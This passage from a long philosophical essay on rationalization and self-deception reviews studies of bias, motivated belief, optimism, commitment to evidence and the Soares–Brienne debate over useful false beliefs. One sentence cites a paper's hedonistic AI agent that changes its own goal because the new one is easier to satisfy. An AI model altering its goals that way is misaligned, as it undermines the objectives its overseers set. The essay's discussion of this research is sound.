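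These results support the original finding but do not repeat it exactly. The first study's figures of 12 and 8 seconds are unreliable estimates of the effect's size because the study was small, like the police-chief experiment whose result did not replicate in a much larger sample.

Uncertainty about what caused an action seems to make denial easier. Quattrone and Tversky suggested that their students could sincerely deny having interfered because most people think pain thresholds are beyond their control. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer reached a similar view in *Self-deception requires vagueness* (2010), based on four experiments in which people tracked dots. They concluded that people can treat their own interference as something they merely observed only if the situation is imprecise enough. Tom has this leeway when he stops at two glasses on the evening after his sister's visit. He can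 take it as a sign of how much he naturally wants to drink, although he was making an effort because of what she had said.

### Seeing bias in other people

Tom would probably recognize the same excuses in a colleague. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this difference in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). In their surveys, people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates in a seminar or fellow travellers at an airport.

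Such ratings don't prove that anyone is wrong, for the reason Harris and Hahn gave about ratings of personal risk. Two other studies in the paper provide stronger evidence. In one, people who had rated themselves as better than average read how that bias could have affected them, then insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective. In the other, people explained their own test results in self-serving ways and considered these explanations unbiased, but saw bias when their peers did the same.

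Intelligence doesn't seem to prevent people's blind spot about their own biases. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) found this blind spot for many well-known reasoning errors, and if anything it was larger in people with higher cognitive ability. People without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors, so when people admit they may be biased, that apparently doesn't mean they are less biased.

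People miss their own bias partly because of where they look for it. Pronin and Matthew Kugler (2007) found that people judge their own bias more by their thoughts and feelings than by their behaviour, but give thoughts less weight when judging others. This difference remained even when observers had access to the other person's thoughts. People stopped claiming to be less biased than others only after the researchers taught them how much of judgment happens outside awareness.

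### Checking with the same standard

Suppose that Tom takes his sister's question seriously and thinks it over again that night. He looks for a wish to deceive himself, finds only reasons, and goes through them again. He remembers an evening when he stopped at two, and it convinces him as it did before, because he still needs to be only 65 per cent confident. The second check feels like confirmation, but it uses the same low standard as the first, just as weighing himself twice on scales that read three kilos too low would repeat the error.

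He would do no better if he had loosened his success criterion instead. If "under control" has come to mean that he never misses work, he will test himself against that and pass. A biased search can also mislead him, because he can carefully weigh the evenings he remembers and still leave out the ones he has stopped thinking about. More effort might even strengthen his belief, since each review gives him another chance to find a good excuse.

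Introspection can reveal his remaining doubt, which is considerable at 67 per cent, and might remind him of what he decided in January. But he can't tell from that doubt how much confidence he should have required, and he can dismiss January's rule by the same lenient reasoning. He would learn more by noticing where he takes the bottles.

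## Does rationalizing ever benefit the one who does it?

Rationalizing can benefit a person by making her more persuasive, giving her something to look forward to, or getting her to start work she would otherwise put off. But some well-known arguments for such benefits show only that the habit helped people's ancestors leave descendants, or that it helps a group. It could do either without getting a person what she wants. Other arguments are about people who explain an act after doing it but don't loosen any standard.

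Dana's excuses at the newsstand let her keep the extra $19 without feeling guilty. They benefit her if all she wants is money and an easy mind, but if she also wants to be honest, they advance one of her goals and set back another. Natural selection would favour rationalizing if people who did it raised more children, even if it gave them nothing they cared about.

### Persuading other people

*The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) argues that self-deception evolved because it removes the signs that might give a conscious liar away and spares the deceiver the mental effort of lying. For example, a man who lies to sell a car with a failing gearbox has to keep his voice steady and remember what he has told each buyer. If he had convinced himself that the gearbox was fine, he would have neither problem.

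Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested whether people deceive themselves to better persuade others in *Deception and self-deception* (2019), with 688 people in two experiments. After a difficult test, half of them learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. In private, they then overrated their performance more than the other half did. The researchers also raised some people's confidence with partly random feedback, and these people were more persuasive. Since chance had made them more confident, the confidence itself probably helped them persuade others.

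This is good evidence that self-deceivers can gain something they want. But they still hold the false belief after the conversation ends. If nobody buys the car, a seller who has convinced himself it is safe may drive his own family on the motorway in it. People in short experiments seldom have to live with their mistaken beliefs for long, so these studies measure the gain better than the harm.

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber made the broader claim that reasoning itself evolved so that people could produce and judge arguments meant to persuade, because humans depend heavily on what others tell them and are vulnerable to misinformation. On this view, someone can think only of reasons for her own opinion because her listeners will supply the objections.

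If so, people should reason better when they can argue. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, only 9 per cent of students working alone solved Wason's card puzzle, compared with 75 per cent of groups that discussed it. The groups had five or six members, so only about 40 per cent of them would have included someone who could solve it alone. Discussion apparently helped some groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

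Rationalizing mainly benefits the group, and only if its members disagree and can recognize a good objection. Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that a community of researchers may gain from having passionate defenders of unpopular theories. But they doubt that critics will dispose of bad arguments so quickly that nobody need care why a philosopher holds a view. Their reasons are that the quality of a moral or philosophical argument is hard to judge, and that members of a community may all be biased towards the same conclusions.

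People may also have found new uses for an ability that evolved for arguing. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, suggests that reasoning came to support reflective thought and important decisions. But someone deciding alone whether to have an operation has no opponent to raise the objections she leaves out.

### Rationalizing alone

Wentworth's late-night game of Civ fits neither social account well, because he has nobody else to persuade that he should play one more turn. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* also describes excuses that do social harm. People often insist they did nothing wrong even when an apology would plainly leave them better off. Wentworth accepts that the social account fits some cases, such as a man who is two hours late to pick up his partner because he was enjoying a conversation. The man will find it easier to convince his partner that he was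 justified if he can believe it himself.

A defender of the social account could reply that people rehearse excuses for an imaginary audience, or that a habit that is useful around others persists when they are alone. Wentworth objects that nobody would have predicted the Civ case from the theory.

He also rejects the assumption that the habit must be useful because evolution hasn't removed it. Human brains have been changing quickly, and people vary widely in mental abilities that probably affected survival, so there is little reason to expect evolution to have removed every flaw already. Even if the habit did help an ancestor, that doesn't mean it helps the player, who will still be tired in the morning.

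One of Wentworth's readers suggests that rationalizing can help even without an audience. Someone torn between two nearly equal options may do better to talk herself into one than to keep wavering. This seems right, but she could also toss a coin and stick to the result without believing anything false about either option.

Wentworth adds, partly as a joke, that anyone who wants to keep rationalizing has a motive to believe it is good for people. He recommends discounting arguments for its benefits somewhat, but not dismissing them.

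### Pleasant expectations

In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker argue that a little optimism can benefit a person even if nobody else is involved. People enjoy looking forward to good things, so a belief can give them pleasure as well as guide their decisions.

Suppose a baker would make the highest expected profit by baking 100 cakes for Saturday's fair, which is also the number she can reasonably expect to sell. She thinks about the fair all week, and each extra cake she expects to sell gives her pleasure worth 10 pence. If she persuades herself that she will sell 101, she gains 10 pence of pleasure and bakes one cake too many. This costs her very little, because the extra cake was almost worth baking anyway. Each further cake is less likely to sell than the last, so the losses grow faster than the number of extra cakes. If she overestimates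 by *d* cakes, let the lost profit be *d*²/2 pence. Her overall gain is then

10*d* − *d*²/2

| Overestimate | Pleasure | Lost profit | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cake | 10p | 0.5p | 9.5p |
| 10 cakes | 100p | 50p | 50p |
| 20 cakes | 200p | 200p | 0p |
| 30 cakes | 300p | 450p | −150p |

Economists call the pleasure a first-order gain because it grows in proportion to the error. The lost profit is a second-order loss because it grows with the square of the error, so it is tiny when the error is small. Brunnermeier and Parker show that people whose beliefs best balanced the pleasure against the lost profit would, for example, overestimate the returns on their investments.

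The baker herself gets a benefit she wants, but only by believing something her evidence doesn't support. The result also depends on several assumptions. If she felt 10 pence of disappointment on Saturday for each expected sale she didn't make, that would cancel out her pleasure during the week. If she had already overestimated by 10 cakes for some other reason, overestimating by one more would lose her slightly more than she gained. And some errors are harmful even when small. A lorry driver who slightly overestimates a bridge's weight limit may break the bridge.

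It is also unclear how she could find the best amount of optimism. She would need to know the true figure to decide how far to depart from it, and knowing it would spoil the pleasure. Brunnermeier and Parker's model describes which beliefs would serve people best but doesn't explain how people come to hold them.

The theory suggests that people should favor pleasant beliefs, especially when mistakes do them little harm. Thaler's experiments with good news did not support this, but most of that news was about other people, while the baker is optimistic about her own week.

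### Confidence and weak will

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole describe how overconfidence could help someone who gives too much weight to the present. Suppose Sam plans on Sunday to spend Monday studying for an exam. Studying will cause him 10 units of discomfort, and passing the exam, weeks later, is worth 30. He has a 50 per cent chance of passing if he studies and none if he doesn't, so studying is worth 15 on average, which outweighs the discomfort.

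On Monday, Sam gives anything in the future only half its weight. The benefit of studying looks like 7.5 and the discomfort still counts as 10, so he goes out instead. If he had believed he had a 70 per cent chance of passing, the benefit would have looked like 10.5, and he would have studied. By the values he had on Sunday, this false belief would have left him 5 units better off.

Sam might come to hold this belief by forgetting a warning. Suppose his teacher warned the weaker half of the class, who had a 50 per cent chance of passing, and said nothing to the rest, who had a 70 per cent chance. Sam was warned, but if he forgets this, he will conclude that he is one of the stronger students. He won't have lowered his evidential threshold, since his belief will fit the evidence he remembers, but he will have got rid of the evidence against it.

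However, Sam may know that he tends to forget warnings. Then he can't infer anything from not remembering one, and he should put his chance at 60 per cent, the average for the class. He estimates the benefit of studying at 9, so he doesn't study. The same suspicion would stop him if he really hadn't been warned, although studying would then have been worth 21 to him. Bénabou and Tirole include this kind of self-suspicion in their model and find that a habit of protecting one's confidence can leave a person worse off.

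Confidence can also lead someone to do a task that isn't worth doing. If Sam had only a 20 per cent chance of passing, he would gain 6 units on average by studying and lose 10, so he would be right to give up. He could also overcome his weak will by giving a friend a deposit worth 3 units, which he would lose if he didn't study on Monday. At his true chance of 50 per cent, this would be enough to get him to study, and he wouldn't have to forget anything.

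### Learning from one's own actions

Cushman (2020) suggests in *Rationalization is rational* that people may also learn something true by inventing reasons for what they have done. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or social norms, without any calculation. For example, an infant who crawls to the edge of a drop pulls back by instinct, without needing to believe that heights are dangerous. Cushman suggests that the infant may then construct and adopt a belief or desire that would have made pulling back sensible, such as the belief that heights are dangerous. The explanation is false, because this belief didn't cause the action. But the belief itself is true, since infants have the instinct because falls are dangerous. It is also more flexible than the instinct, because the infant can use it in planning.

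Cushman describes the inference with Bayes' theorem:

*P*(beliefs and desires given action) ∝ *P*(action given beliefs and desires) × *P*(beliefs and desires)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A woman who recoils from a snake could explain this by supposing that snakes bite or that they shoot crossbows. Either belief would make recoiling sensible, but the second has a very low prior probability, so she should choose the first.

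Whether someone learns anything by rationalizing an action depends on what produced it. Suppose a woman recoils from a snake she had thought was 30 per cent likely to be dangerous. If people instinctively recoil from 80 per cent of dangerous animals and 20 per cent of harmless ones, noticing that she recoiled should raise her estimate to 63 per cent. Dana would have wanted to keep the $20 whether or not it was fair, so she can learn almost nothing about fairness from having kept it.

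The woman with the snake looks for her reasons afterwards, without loosening a standard. Ellis and Schwitzgebel therefore object, in a commentary published with Cushman's article, that he leaves out the usual kind of rationalization. Dana made her excuses before she walked away, and they may have allowed her to do it. In his reply, Cushman distinguishes "self-serving" rationalization, a form of motivated reasoning, from "self-benefitting" rationalization, which extracts information. He expects the first to make reasoning worse in general and the second to improve it.

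It is uncertain how much of the second kind there is. One of Cushman's main examples is a 2010 experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, who tricked people into thinking they had unconsciously chosen one holiday destination over another. People then rated the "chosen" place higher, but Tom Stafford points out in another commentary that the change was only about 0.07 on a six-point scale. Cushman replies that people can't learn anything from a random choice, so those who reason well should hardly change their minds. This is a fair answer to the objection about size, but it also means the experiment can't show people learning anything useful.

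Cushman's example of food taboos has a similar weakness. Pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain seafood, most of which is toxic. Cushman suggests that a woman who followed the custom without knowing why could infer the danger and keep the food from her baby too. But Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer note that when researchers interviewed the women, most already believed the food was risky.

Better support comes from a puzzle that Wim De Neys describes. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. People who get it right often do so at once, then need time to explain why. They are looking for reasons to support a conclusion they already have, but they can check those reasons with arithmetic. The explanation can also help them convince someone else.

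Several commentaries argue that people invent reasons mostly for other purposes. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think the purpose is to protect one's reputation. They cite evidence that people are more likely to rationalize what they have done in public, and that people who have to justify a choice sometimes choose a worse option that is easier to defend. Jake Quilty-Dunn thinks rationalizing protects people's good opinion of themselves and so keeps them motivated. In one of his examples, people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to believe that cows have emotions than people who had just eaten cashews. Eating beef gives people a reason to want cows to have simple minds, even though it provides no evidence that they do.

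Even someone who sincerely tries to learn from her own behaviour, without wanting any particular answer, may loosen her standard of evidence by counting the same evidence repeatedly. Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka imagine a dog owner who is inclined to walk along the road instead of the river and concludes that the river must be dangerous. The next day, the same inclination leads her to take the road again, and she becomes more afraid of the river. Suppose she first thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the river was dangerous, and her choice really was twice as likely if it was. She should raise her estimate to 67 per cent and stop there. If she treated the same inclination as new evidence each day, she would reach 80 per cent on the second day and 89 per cent on the third.

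Instincts and customs can also be out of date. Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg describe a worker who notices that his older colleagues save little for retirement, and finds reasons to do the same. The colleagues have more generous pensions, so what was sensible for them could leave him poor. He will retire only once, so he will discover the mistake too late to learn from it. Cushman's argument is more convincing for dangers that people have faced for thousands of years, or for habits whose results are quickly apparent.

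Rationalizing may also improve people's desires without making their lives better. When Cushman writes that it improves desires, he means that it makes those desires better suited to survival and reproduction, and he leaves it to philosophers to decide whether that is the improvement they want. A woman who notices her urge for revenge and concludes that revenge is worth having may have adopted a desire that served her ancestors, but it could still ruin her life if she wanted peace more.

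### Coming to like what one has

The philosopher Kevin Dorst defends people who come to like whatever they have ended up with. In a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm, people rated household appliances, chose one of two to keep, and then rated them again. They tended to rate the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. Part of this change may only reflect preferences that the first ratings missed, since the shift was far smaller in the holiday experiment, where the choices were random. Dorst argues that a real change of preference would often be rational too.

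Suppose someone has agreed to go to a musical that doesn't much interest her. She would get 4 units of enjoyment from it. Listening to the songs beforehand would be a chore that would take away 1 unit, but it would add 3 to her enjoyment of the evening, for a net total of 6. If she were staying at home, the chore would bring her no benefit. On Dorst's view, people who have just made a choice are in a similar position. They can't change what they will get, but they can still affect how much they enjoy it, for example by resolving to eat more toast after buying a toaster.

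This benefits the agent, judged by her own goals, and doesn't require her to loosen a standard. She expects to enjoy the toaster, and she will. She would loosen a standard if she also concluded that she had chosen wisely, or that the coffee-maker would have made her less happy, because eating toast doesn't make either claim true.

One objection is that people whose preferences change predictably are easy to exploit. For example, a shopper might buy a toaster for $10 and immediately agree to sell it in a month for $11. By then she has grown so fond of it that she pays $12 to get it back. She has the same toaster and has lost a dollar. Dorst answers that people rarely meet anyone who tries this, while the happiness they gain is nearly certain. She could also refuse the sale if she foresaw how fond of the toaster she would become.

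The argument works best when the agent's own enjoyment is what matters. The student with the thesis chapter could learn to love drafts with unchecked quotations, much as the hedonistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' paper changes its goal because the new one will satisfy it. But she wanted a sound chapter, and liking this draft won't correct its page numbers.

Whether rationalizing helps also depends on whether the choice is really over. Suppose a man buys an expensive ski pass and then hurts his knee. He would be happier at home, and skiing could make the injury worse without getting his money back. But skiing would let him feel that he was right to buy the pass. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2021) models people who will give up something now to make an earlier mistake look reasonable. The theory predicts that sunk costs, meaning money or effort a person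 can't get back, will affect later choices.

### What it costs

Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that rationalizing may make people happier and help them influence others. They object to its effects on people's beliefs and on their chances of correcting those beliefs.

The most direct harm is overconfidence. A small error can do little harm, as in the baker's case, but small errors add up. In a long argument, a person has to decide which facts to trust, which objections to take seriously and which comparisons are fair. If she made ten such judgements and each exaggerated the odds of her conclusion by a factor of 1.2, her confidence would rise from 50 to 86 per cent. If she were a juror, much of the harm would fall on the defendant.

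Rationalizing also makes it harder for other people to correct Dana. When people give their real reason for a belief, a critic can change their minds by showing that the reason is bad. If a critic refuted Dana's excuse, she would only find another. Her excuses may protect her reputation, as Altay and Mercier suggest, but they do so by hiding her real reason, which a critic would need to know to change her mind.

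She has the same trouble when she examines herself. To learn from her own actions as Cushman describes, she needs to judge whether a reliable instinct or a convenient wish produced them. If she believes that the wet newspapers persuaded her, she has no reason to ask what part the $20 played. In a commentary on Cushman's article, D'Cruz gives the example of a scientist who decides that her colleagues can't understand her original ideas. Believing this is more pleasant than admitting that her research is unsound, but she may keep believing it until she has lost the career she wanted.

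Finally, people's blind spot about their own biases can make them distrust each other. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine Sara seeing Camila rationalize and beginning to trust her less. Camila doesn't notice her own rationalizing and thinks Sara is the one doing it. When each learns what the other thinks, they trust each other still less, and each loses someone who might have told her something true.

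Schwitzgebel and Ellis conclude that rationalizing does more epistemic harm than good. People can still gain from it in other ways, as those who talked up their test results for money probably did. Unlike the scientist, they didn't have to plan a career around what they had come to believe.

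## Why commit to truth instead of weighing it against other goals?

Rationalizing sometimes helps, so a sensible person might decide to follow the evidence but make an exception when that would serve her better. Some philosophers object that what she ought to believe doesn't depend on her goals. A practical objection applies even if she values truth only as a means. She would have to judge each exception while wanting to make it, and if she judged badly, she might never find out. She may therefore do better with an epistemic commitment, which rules out such exceptions. Whether she would depends on how well she can tell good exceptions from bad ones and how much harm her mistakes do.

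### Evidence nobody wanted

Instrumentalists see following the evidence as a means to an end. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, gives the philosopher Richard Foley as an example. Foley holds that epistemic rationality serves the goal of now believing what is true and now not believing what is false. If people's reasons to follow the evidence come from a goal they have, anyone without that goal should have no such reason.

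Thomas Kelly argued in 2003 that evidence gives people reasons to believe something even when they don't have the goal of learning the truth about it. Suppose a reader refuses to look at a summary of her crime novel because it names the villain, but then a stranger on a train tells her that the butler did it. Although she didn't want to know, she now has strong evidence against the butler, and if she went on thinking him innocent, she would be as unreasonable as someone who had been eager to find out.

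An instrumentalist could answer that she has a general goal of believing truths, including truths about the butler. Kelly denies that people always have such a goal. To borrow Berker's example, few people want to know the phone number of the 323rd person in an old directory for Wichita, Kansas, but someone who happened to read the number there would have good reason to believe it.

A better answer is that the goal belongs to the practice of assessing beliefs, whether or not the believer shares it, just as a chess move can be bad even if the player doesn't care about winning. Berker calls this broader view epistemic teleology. On this view, we assess beliefs by how well they promote true belief and prevent false belief. Kelly's objection doesn't apply to it, so Berker offers a different one.

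### One false belief for many true ones

Berker's main example comes from the philosophers Roderick Firth and Richard Fumerton. After thinking hard about it, a scientist has concluded that God doesn't exist. A religious organization will pay for his research, but only if he believes in God, and he is too bad a liar to fake it. With the money, he would discover many important truths and correct many errors.

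If the point of believing is to have true beliefs and avoid false ones, the scientist seems to have a good reason to believe in God, because he would give up one true belief and gain perhaps a thousand. But most people would say that the belief was unjustified, even if he stood to gain a million. Whether he is justified seems to depend only on his evidence about God.

Berker compares this to a familiar complaint about moral theories that add up benefits across people. Such theories can permit a doctor to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, and critics say they ignore the separateness of persons. Berker thinks epistemic teleology ignores the "separateness of propositions". Nearly everyone accepts that some trade-offs between people are right, but Berker holds that no trade-off between propositions can ever justify a belief.

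Foley's word "now" seems to exclude the scientist's discoveries, because they all lie in the future, but it doesn't exclude every such benefit. Suppose a man holds many accurate opinions only while he also believes, falsely, that he is a genius, because without that belief he panics and can't think straight. The benefit comes at the same moment as the false belief, which still seems unjustified. A teleologist could also refuse to count anything that a belief merely causes. Berker asks why anyone who thinks true beliefs are worth promoting would refuse, other than to avoid the problem.

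These are strong arguments about what makes a belief justified, but they don't settle what the scientist should do. He may have excellent practical reasons to get himself to believe in God, if he can. Daria would accept that her belief in astrology is unjustified but say that it makes her happy. To give either of them a reason to stop, we have to appeal to something they want.

### The case for a fixed policy

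An agent that values truth only because it helps to get money, health and peace of mind will follow the evidence unless it expects an exception to serve those goals better. It therefore needs some way to tell when an exception would help.

Yudkowsky argues in *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* that weighing truth against other goals is harder than it sounds. A driver deciding whether to be optimistic about his driving needs to know how dangerous the optimism would be, which depends on how well he really drives. Once he knows that, it is too late to fool himself, but if he doesn't know, he is choosing blindly. He may go without a seat belt for years before he learns what harm his optimism did.

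The argument is a little too strong. The driver could know from research on other people that a certain kind of optimism usually does no harm, without knowing anything special about himself. Sam could know that students who feel confident tend to start revising. But this knowledge is about what usually happens, so it supports a general rule and doesn't help much with judging a single case.

The agent also makes that judgment under pressure. Dana reviews her standards of evidence when she is holding somebody else's $19, and her desire for an exception affects how she assesses it. *On idea-driven ideas* (2025) describes a similar danger in groups that follow a leader instead of principles. A clever leader can argue that almost any choice will have the best consequences for some complicated reason, and a fixed principle is useful because it holds regardless of such arguments.

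Finally, a wrong exception can make the harm it causes hard to notice. A cook who adds too much salt soon hears complaints. But if Tom wrongly decides that his drinking is under control, he will blame his tiredness and quarrels on something else, because he has already ruled out drinking as the cause.

Suppose an agent meets 100 tempting exceptions. It would gain 5 units from each of the 20 that are sound and lose 3 from each of the 80 that aren't. If it can't tell them apart and takes them all, it gains 100 units and loses 240, a net loss of 140. If it refuses them all, it ends up with 0, which is better even though it knows that 20 of its refusals are mistakes.

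It may not notice the loss. If it counts half of the unsound exceptions as successes worth 5 units each, it will record 60 successes and 40 failures, for a total gain of 180. From that record, it would conclude that it is good at judging when to make exceptions.

### When the argument works

Real people aren't completely unable to tell sound exceptions from unsound ones. Let *h* be the share of sound exceptions that the agent takes, and *f* the share of unsound ones. With the same numbers, it gains 100 × *h* and loses 240 × *f*, so judging case by case beats refusing everything only if

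*h* / *f* > 240 / 100 = 2.4

The agent must be more than 2.4 times as likely to take a sound exception as an unsound one.

| Agent | Sound exceptions taken | Unsound exceptions taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes everything | 20 | 80 | −140 |
| Judges poorly | 16 | 40 | −40 |
| Judges well | 18 | 24 | +18 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The economist Ronald Heiner proposed a similar "reliability condition" in a 1983 article on why uncertain people follow rules. Living Economics' *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* contrasts his approach with the assumption that people can and should find the best option every time. Heiner argued that people have reason to ignore some opportunities if they aren't good enough at recognizing them.

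The case for commitment is therefore weaker for people with better judgment, and an agent with perfect judgment has no use for commitment. It would take the 20 sound exceptions, refuse the rest and gain 100 units, which it would give up by following the policy. The case also depends on how much each unsound exception loses. If each lost only 1 unit, the agent could take all 100 exceptions and still gain 20 units. Even at the original stakes, it would gain by taking them all if more than 37.5 per cent were sound. Nobody has measured these quantities in ordinary life, so the example shows only how the argument could be right.

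Rare exceptions with very large benefits are the hardest for a fixed policy to handle. If one of the 20 sound exceptions were worth 200 units instead of 5, accepting every exception, sound or not, would bring a net gain of 55 units. A policy could name such exceptions in advance, since a commitment can include exceptions as long as the agent doesn't invent them when tempted. However, people under pressure easily believe that the stakes are enormous.

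Committing to truth interferes with other goals less than it may seem to, because it governs beliefs and leaves actions free. The student can still hand in a chapter she knows is unfinished. A patient can try everything while believing that his chance of recovery is 10 per cent, and a goalkeeper can dive for a penalty she knows she will probably miss. Because people can act on a small chance without believing it is large, many supposed conflicts between truth and success disappear, and the only ones that remain are those in which a person needs the belief itself to succeed.

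### Clifford and James

In 1877, the mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford argued that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. His best-known example is a shipowner who is about to send an old ship to sea with emigrant families aboard. He suspects that it needs expensive repairs, but he reminds himself how many storms it has survived and trusts Providence to protect them, until he sincerely believes that the ship is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance money. Clifford says the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because he had no right to his belief.

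Clifford also thought that people who believe things for bad reasons, even in small matters, become less able to doubt and test what they hear. If so, an unsound exception does further harm by encouraging later ones, and the loss of 3 units in the example could be too low.

William James replied in 1896 that Clifford had considered only the goal of avoiding false beliefs, and not the goal of gaining true ones. People need both goals because, as Berker explains, someone could avoid every false belief by believing nothing, or hold every true belief by believing everything, including contradictions. James thought that a person who stressed only avoiding error was revealing a "private horror of becoming a dupe".

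The balance between the two goals determines how much evidence a belief needs, as the stakes did in Rigoli's formula. James is right that the shipowner can't use evidence about the ship to choose this balance, so a promise to follow the evidence is incomplete until it includes how much evidence is enough. But this doesn't justify choosing a new balance for each belief. The shipowner could choose one balance for all his ships before he knows which of them needs repairs.

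James's other argument is that a person may let her feelings decide a question if the evidence can't settle it, she can't put it off, the choice is important, and both answers are live possibilities for her. Some of his examples are beliefs that help make themselves true, such as trusting that a new acquaintance likes you.

These examples are less of a problem for Clifford than they appear. Suppose that 70 per cent of people like a woman when she expects them to, because she is friendly, but only 30 per cent do when she expects them not to, because she is stiff. If she adopts the hopeful expectation, it will be accurate, so she can choose it without believing anything her evidence doesn't support. Her evidence would not support expecting 95 per cent of people to like her. The shipowner has no such choice, because his confidence doesn't make the ship any safer.

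Placebos can work in much the same way. If a sugar pill relieves pain in people who expect it to, a patient who expects relief may be right. She would be wrong to think the pill contains a drug, but she may not need to think so if placebos also help people who know what they are taking.

James also wanted to defend religious faith, and the truth of a religion doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. A person committed to the evidence could still pray, join a church and live as its members do while remaining unsure. James would probably have found that half-hearted. If the benefits of faith come only with full conviction, a person who remains unsure misses them, and how much that matters depends on what the person values.

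### Productive false beliefs

In *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014), Nate Soares defended holding false beliefs to get work done. He argued that people can't simply decide to be motivated, and that some beliefs they know to be false will motivate them anyway. For example, he thought it moderately probable that he could eventually understand any idea another human had understood, but he treated this as certain when he felt out of his depth. While studying, he also told himself that his willpower never ran out, although he believed that it did. This didn't let him work indefinitely, but he says it saved him from many false alarms about being tired.

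Soares kept these beliefs in mental "compartments" and never fully accepted them, so he could still consult his real opinion. They therefore seem closer to pretence than to self-deception. His most extreme technique lacked this separation. While working to prevent disasters from advanced AI, he trained his intuitions to expect one within about 15 years, though his considered estimate was far less certain.

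Soares's reason was that specialists achieve more. If a problem deserves 30 per cent of the world's research effort, it is better for 30 per cent of researchers to work on it full time than for every researcher to give it 30 per cent of the week. But it is hard to feel full-time enthusiasm for a problem you think is only somewhat more important than the others. He used the false deadline to make his feelings match the decision he had already made.

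Soares supports the general idea with an example from game theory. Suppose one player always cheats, and everyone else will cooperate with you only if you cooperate with the cheat. You should then cooperate with the cheat, which would be foolish in most games. Soares concludes that the best strategy depends on the situation, and that false beliefs can be best for people because they have poor control over their motivation. This shows that sound exceptions are possible, but it doesn't answer the policy argument's objection that people may not be able to recognize them.

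Another weakness of the false deadline is that it would have driven Soares just as hard if he had chosen the wrong problem. Hoffman argues in *The humility argument for honesty* that someone who persuades others by methods that don't rely on the merits of her case should remember that she may be wrong about what is good. If she offers only honest reasons, her listeners have a chance to correct her. Similarly, someone who motivates herself with a false belief loses a chance to notice that she is more enthusiastic than her reasons justify.

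Soares warned that the technique could cause guilt and intense stress, and didn't generally recommend it. He later added a note disowning the whole essay and saying that you can get all the same benefits "without once compromising your epistemics". He based both his claim that the methods worked and his later claim that they were unnecessary on his own experience, so neither is strong evidence about anyone else.

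### Giving up a useful self-deception

*A Dialogue on Doublethink* (2014), a reply to Soares on LessWrong, describes an experiment in the opposite direction. Its author, Brienne, used to be late for everything and had cured this with a false belief. After seeing that a flight left at 2:30, Brienne would come to believe that it left at 2:00 and lose track of the real time. The trick worked for about three years. To avoid walking out of a meeting before the other person was due, Brienne arranged last-minute reminders of the real time.

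Brienne eventually gave up all deliberate self-deception and soon discovered unintentional self-deception as well. A boyfriend had complained for months that Brienne seemed to resent his requests. Brienne had sincerely denied it, but now noticed a small stab of discomfort at one of his requests and realized he was right. Brienne went from noticing and acting on such moments of confusion a couple of times a week before the change to several times a day afterwards.

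Brienne argues that weighing truth against other goals takes too long. People can push an awkward observation aside in a fraction of a second, before they have time to work out whether ignoring it would be useful. Someone who pauses to decide will miss other observations in the meantime. To catch them, she has to pay attention automatically, and she can't learn to do that if she sometimes wants to look away.

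The numerical example left this out by treating each exception separately. Suppose allowing one sound exception gains a person 5 units but makes her miss two unsound ones she would otherwise have caught. Those lose her 6 units, so she is worse off overall. In a comment, Soares summarized Brienne's view as being that allowing even one exception forfeits the benefits of allowing none, and Brienne agreed. That seems too strong. People with imperfect habits still catch many of their mistakes, and someone could perhaps keep one clearly marked exception, such as setting her watch ten minutes fast, without becoming careless about everything else.

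In *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky describes another way for exceptions to spread. A person who protects a falsehood must also resist every truth connected to it, and may end up denying that beliefs need evidence at all. How far this goes depends on how much else the falsehood conflicts with. Someone defending a wrong flight time has to dismiss the ticket, the departures board and what other passengers say about the flight, whereas a person can be wrong about a stranger's phone number and have to dismiss hardly anything else.

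Brienne acknowledges a drawback of giving up the false departure times, which was sometimes being late again. The story is weaker evidence for the benefits, because anyone who resolves to look for moments of confusion will probably report more of them, and Brienne admits to not knowing which ones would have been missed before. It does show that people can believe they are choosing their self-deceptions while also having some they don't control.

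Soares was not convinced. He replied that many people he knew reasoned better than he did but achieved less because they lacked motivation. This is plausible, and more accurate beliefs wouldn't necessarily have got Sam to study. But a false belief isn't the only way to motivate someone. Leaving a deposit with a friend would also have worked for Sam.

Another reader pointed out that the wrong opinion can be safer when a community punishes the right one. Others answered that people can believe one thing and say another. But some people lie badly or feel terrible about lying, and may have to choose between danger and sincerely agreeing with their neighbours. Like the grant-seeking scientist, they might see the benefit clearly before they deceive themselves. This seems the best case for an exception, because the benefit could be someone's life and the temptation isn't what makes it look large.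 A commitment that didn't allow for it would be hard to defend on practical grounds.

### Truth and a group's other values

Groups have a version of the same problem. In a dialogue about appeals to consequences, the LessWrong user Jessicata argued that, as a policy, people in a group should almost never lie or withhold information to get what they want, because doing so damages the truth-seeking norms that help people get what they want in general.

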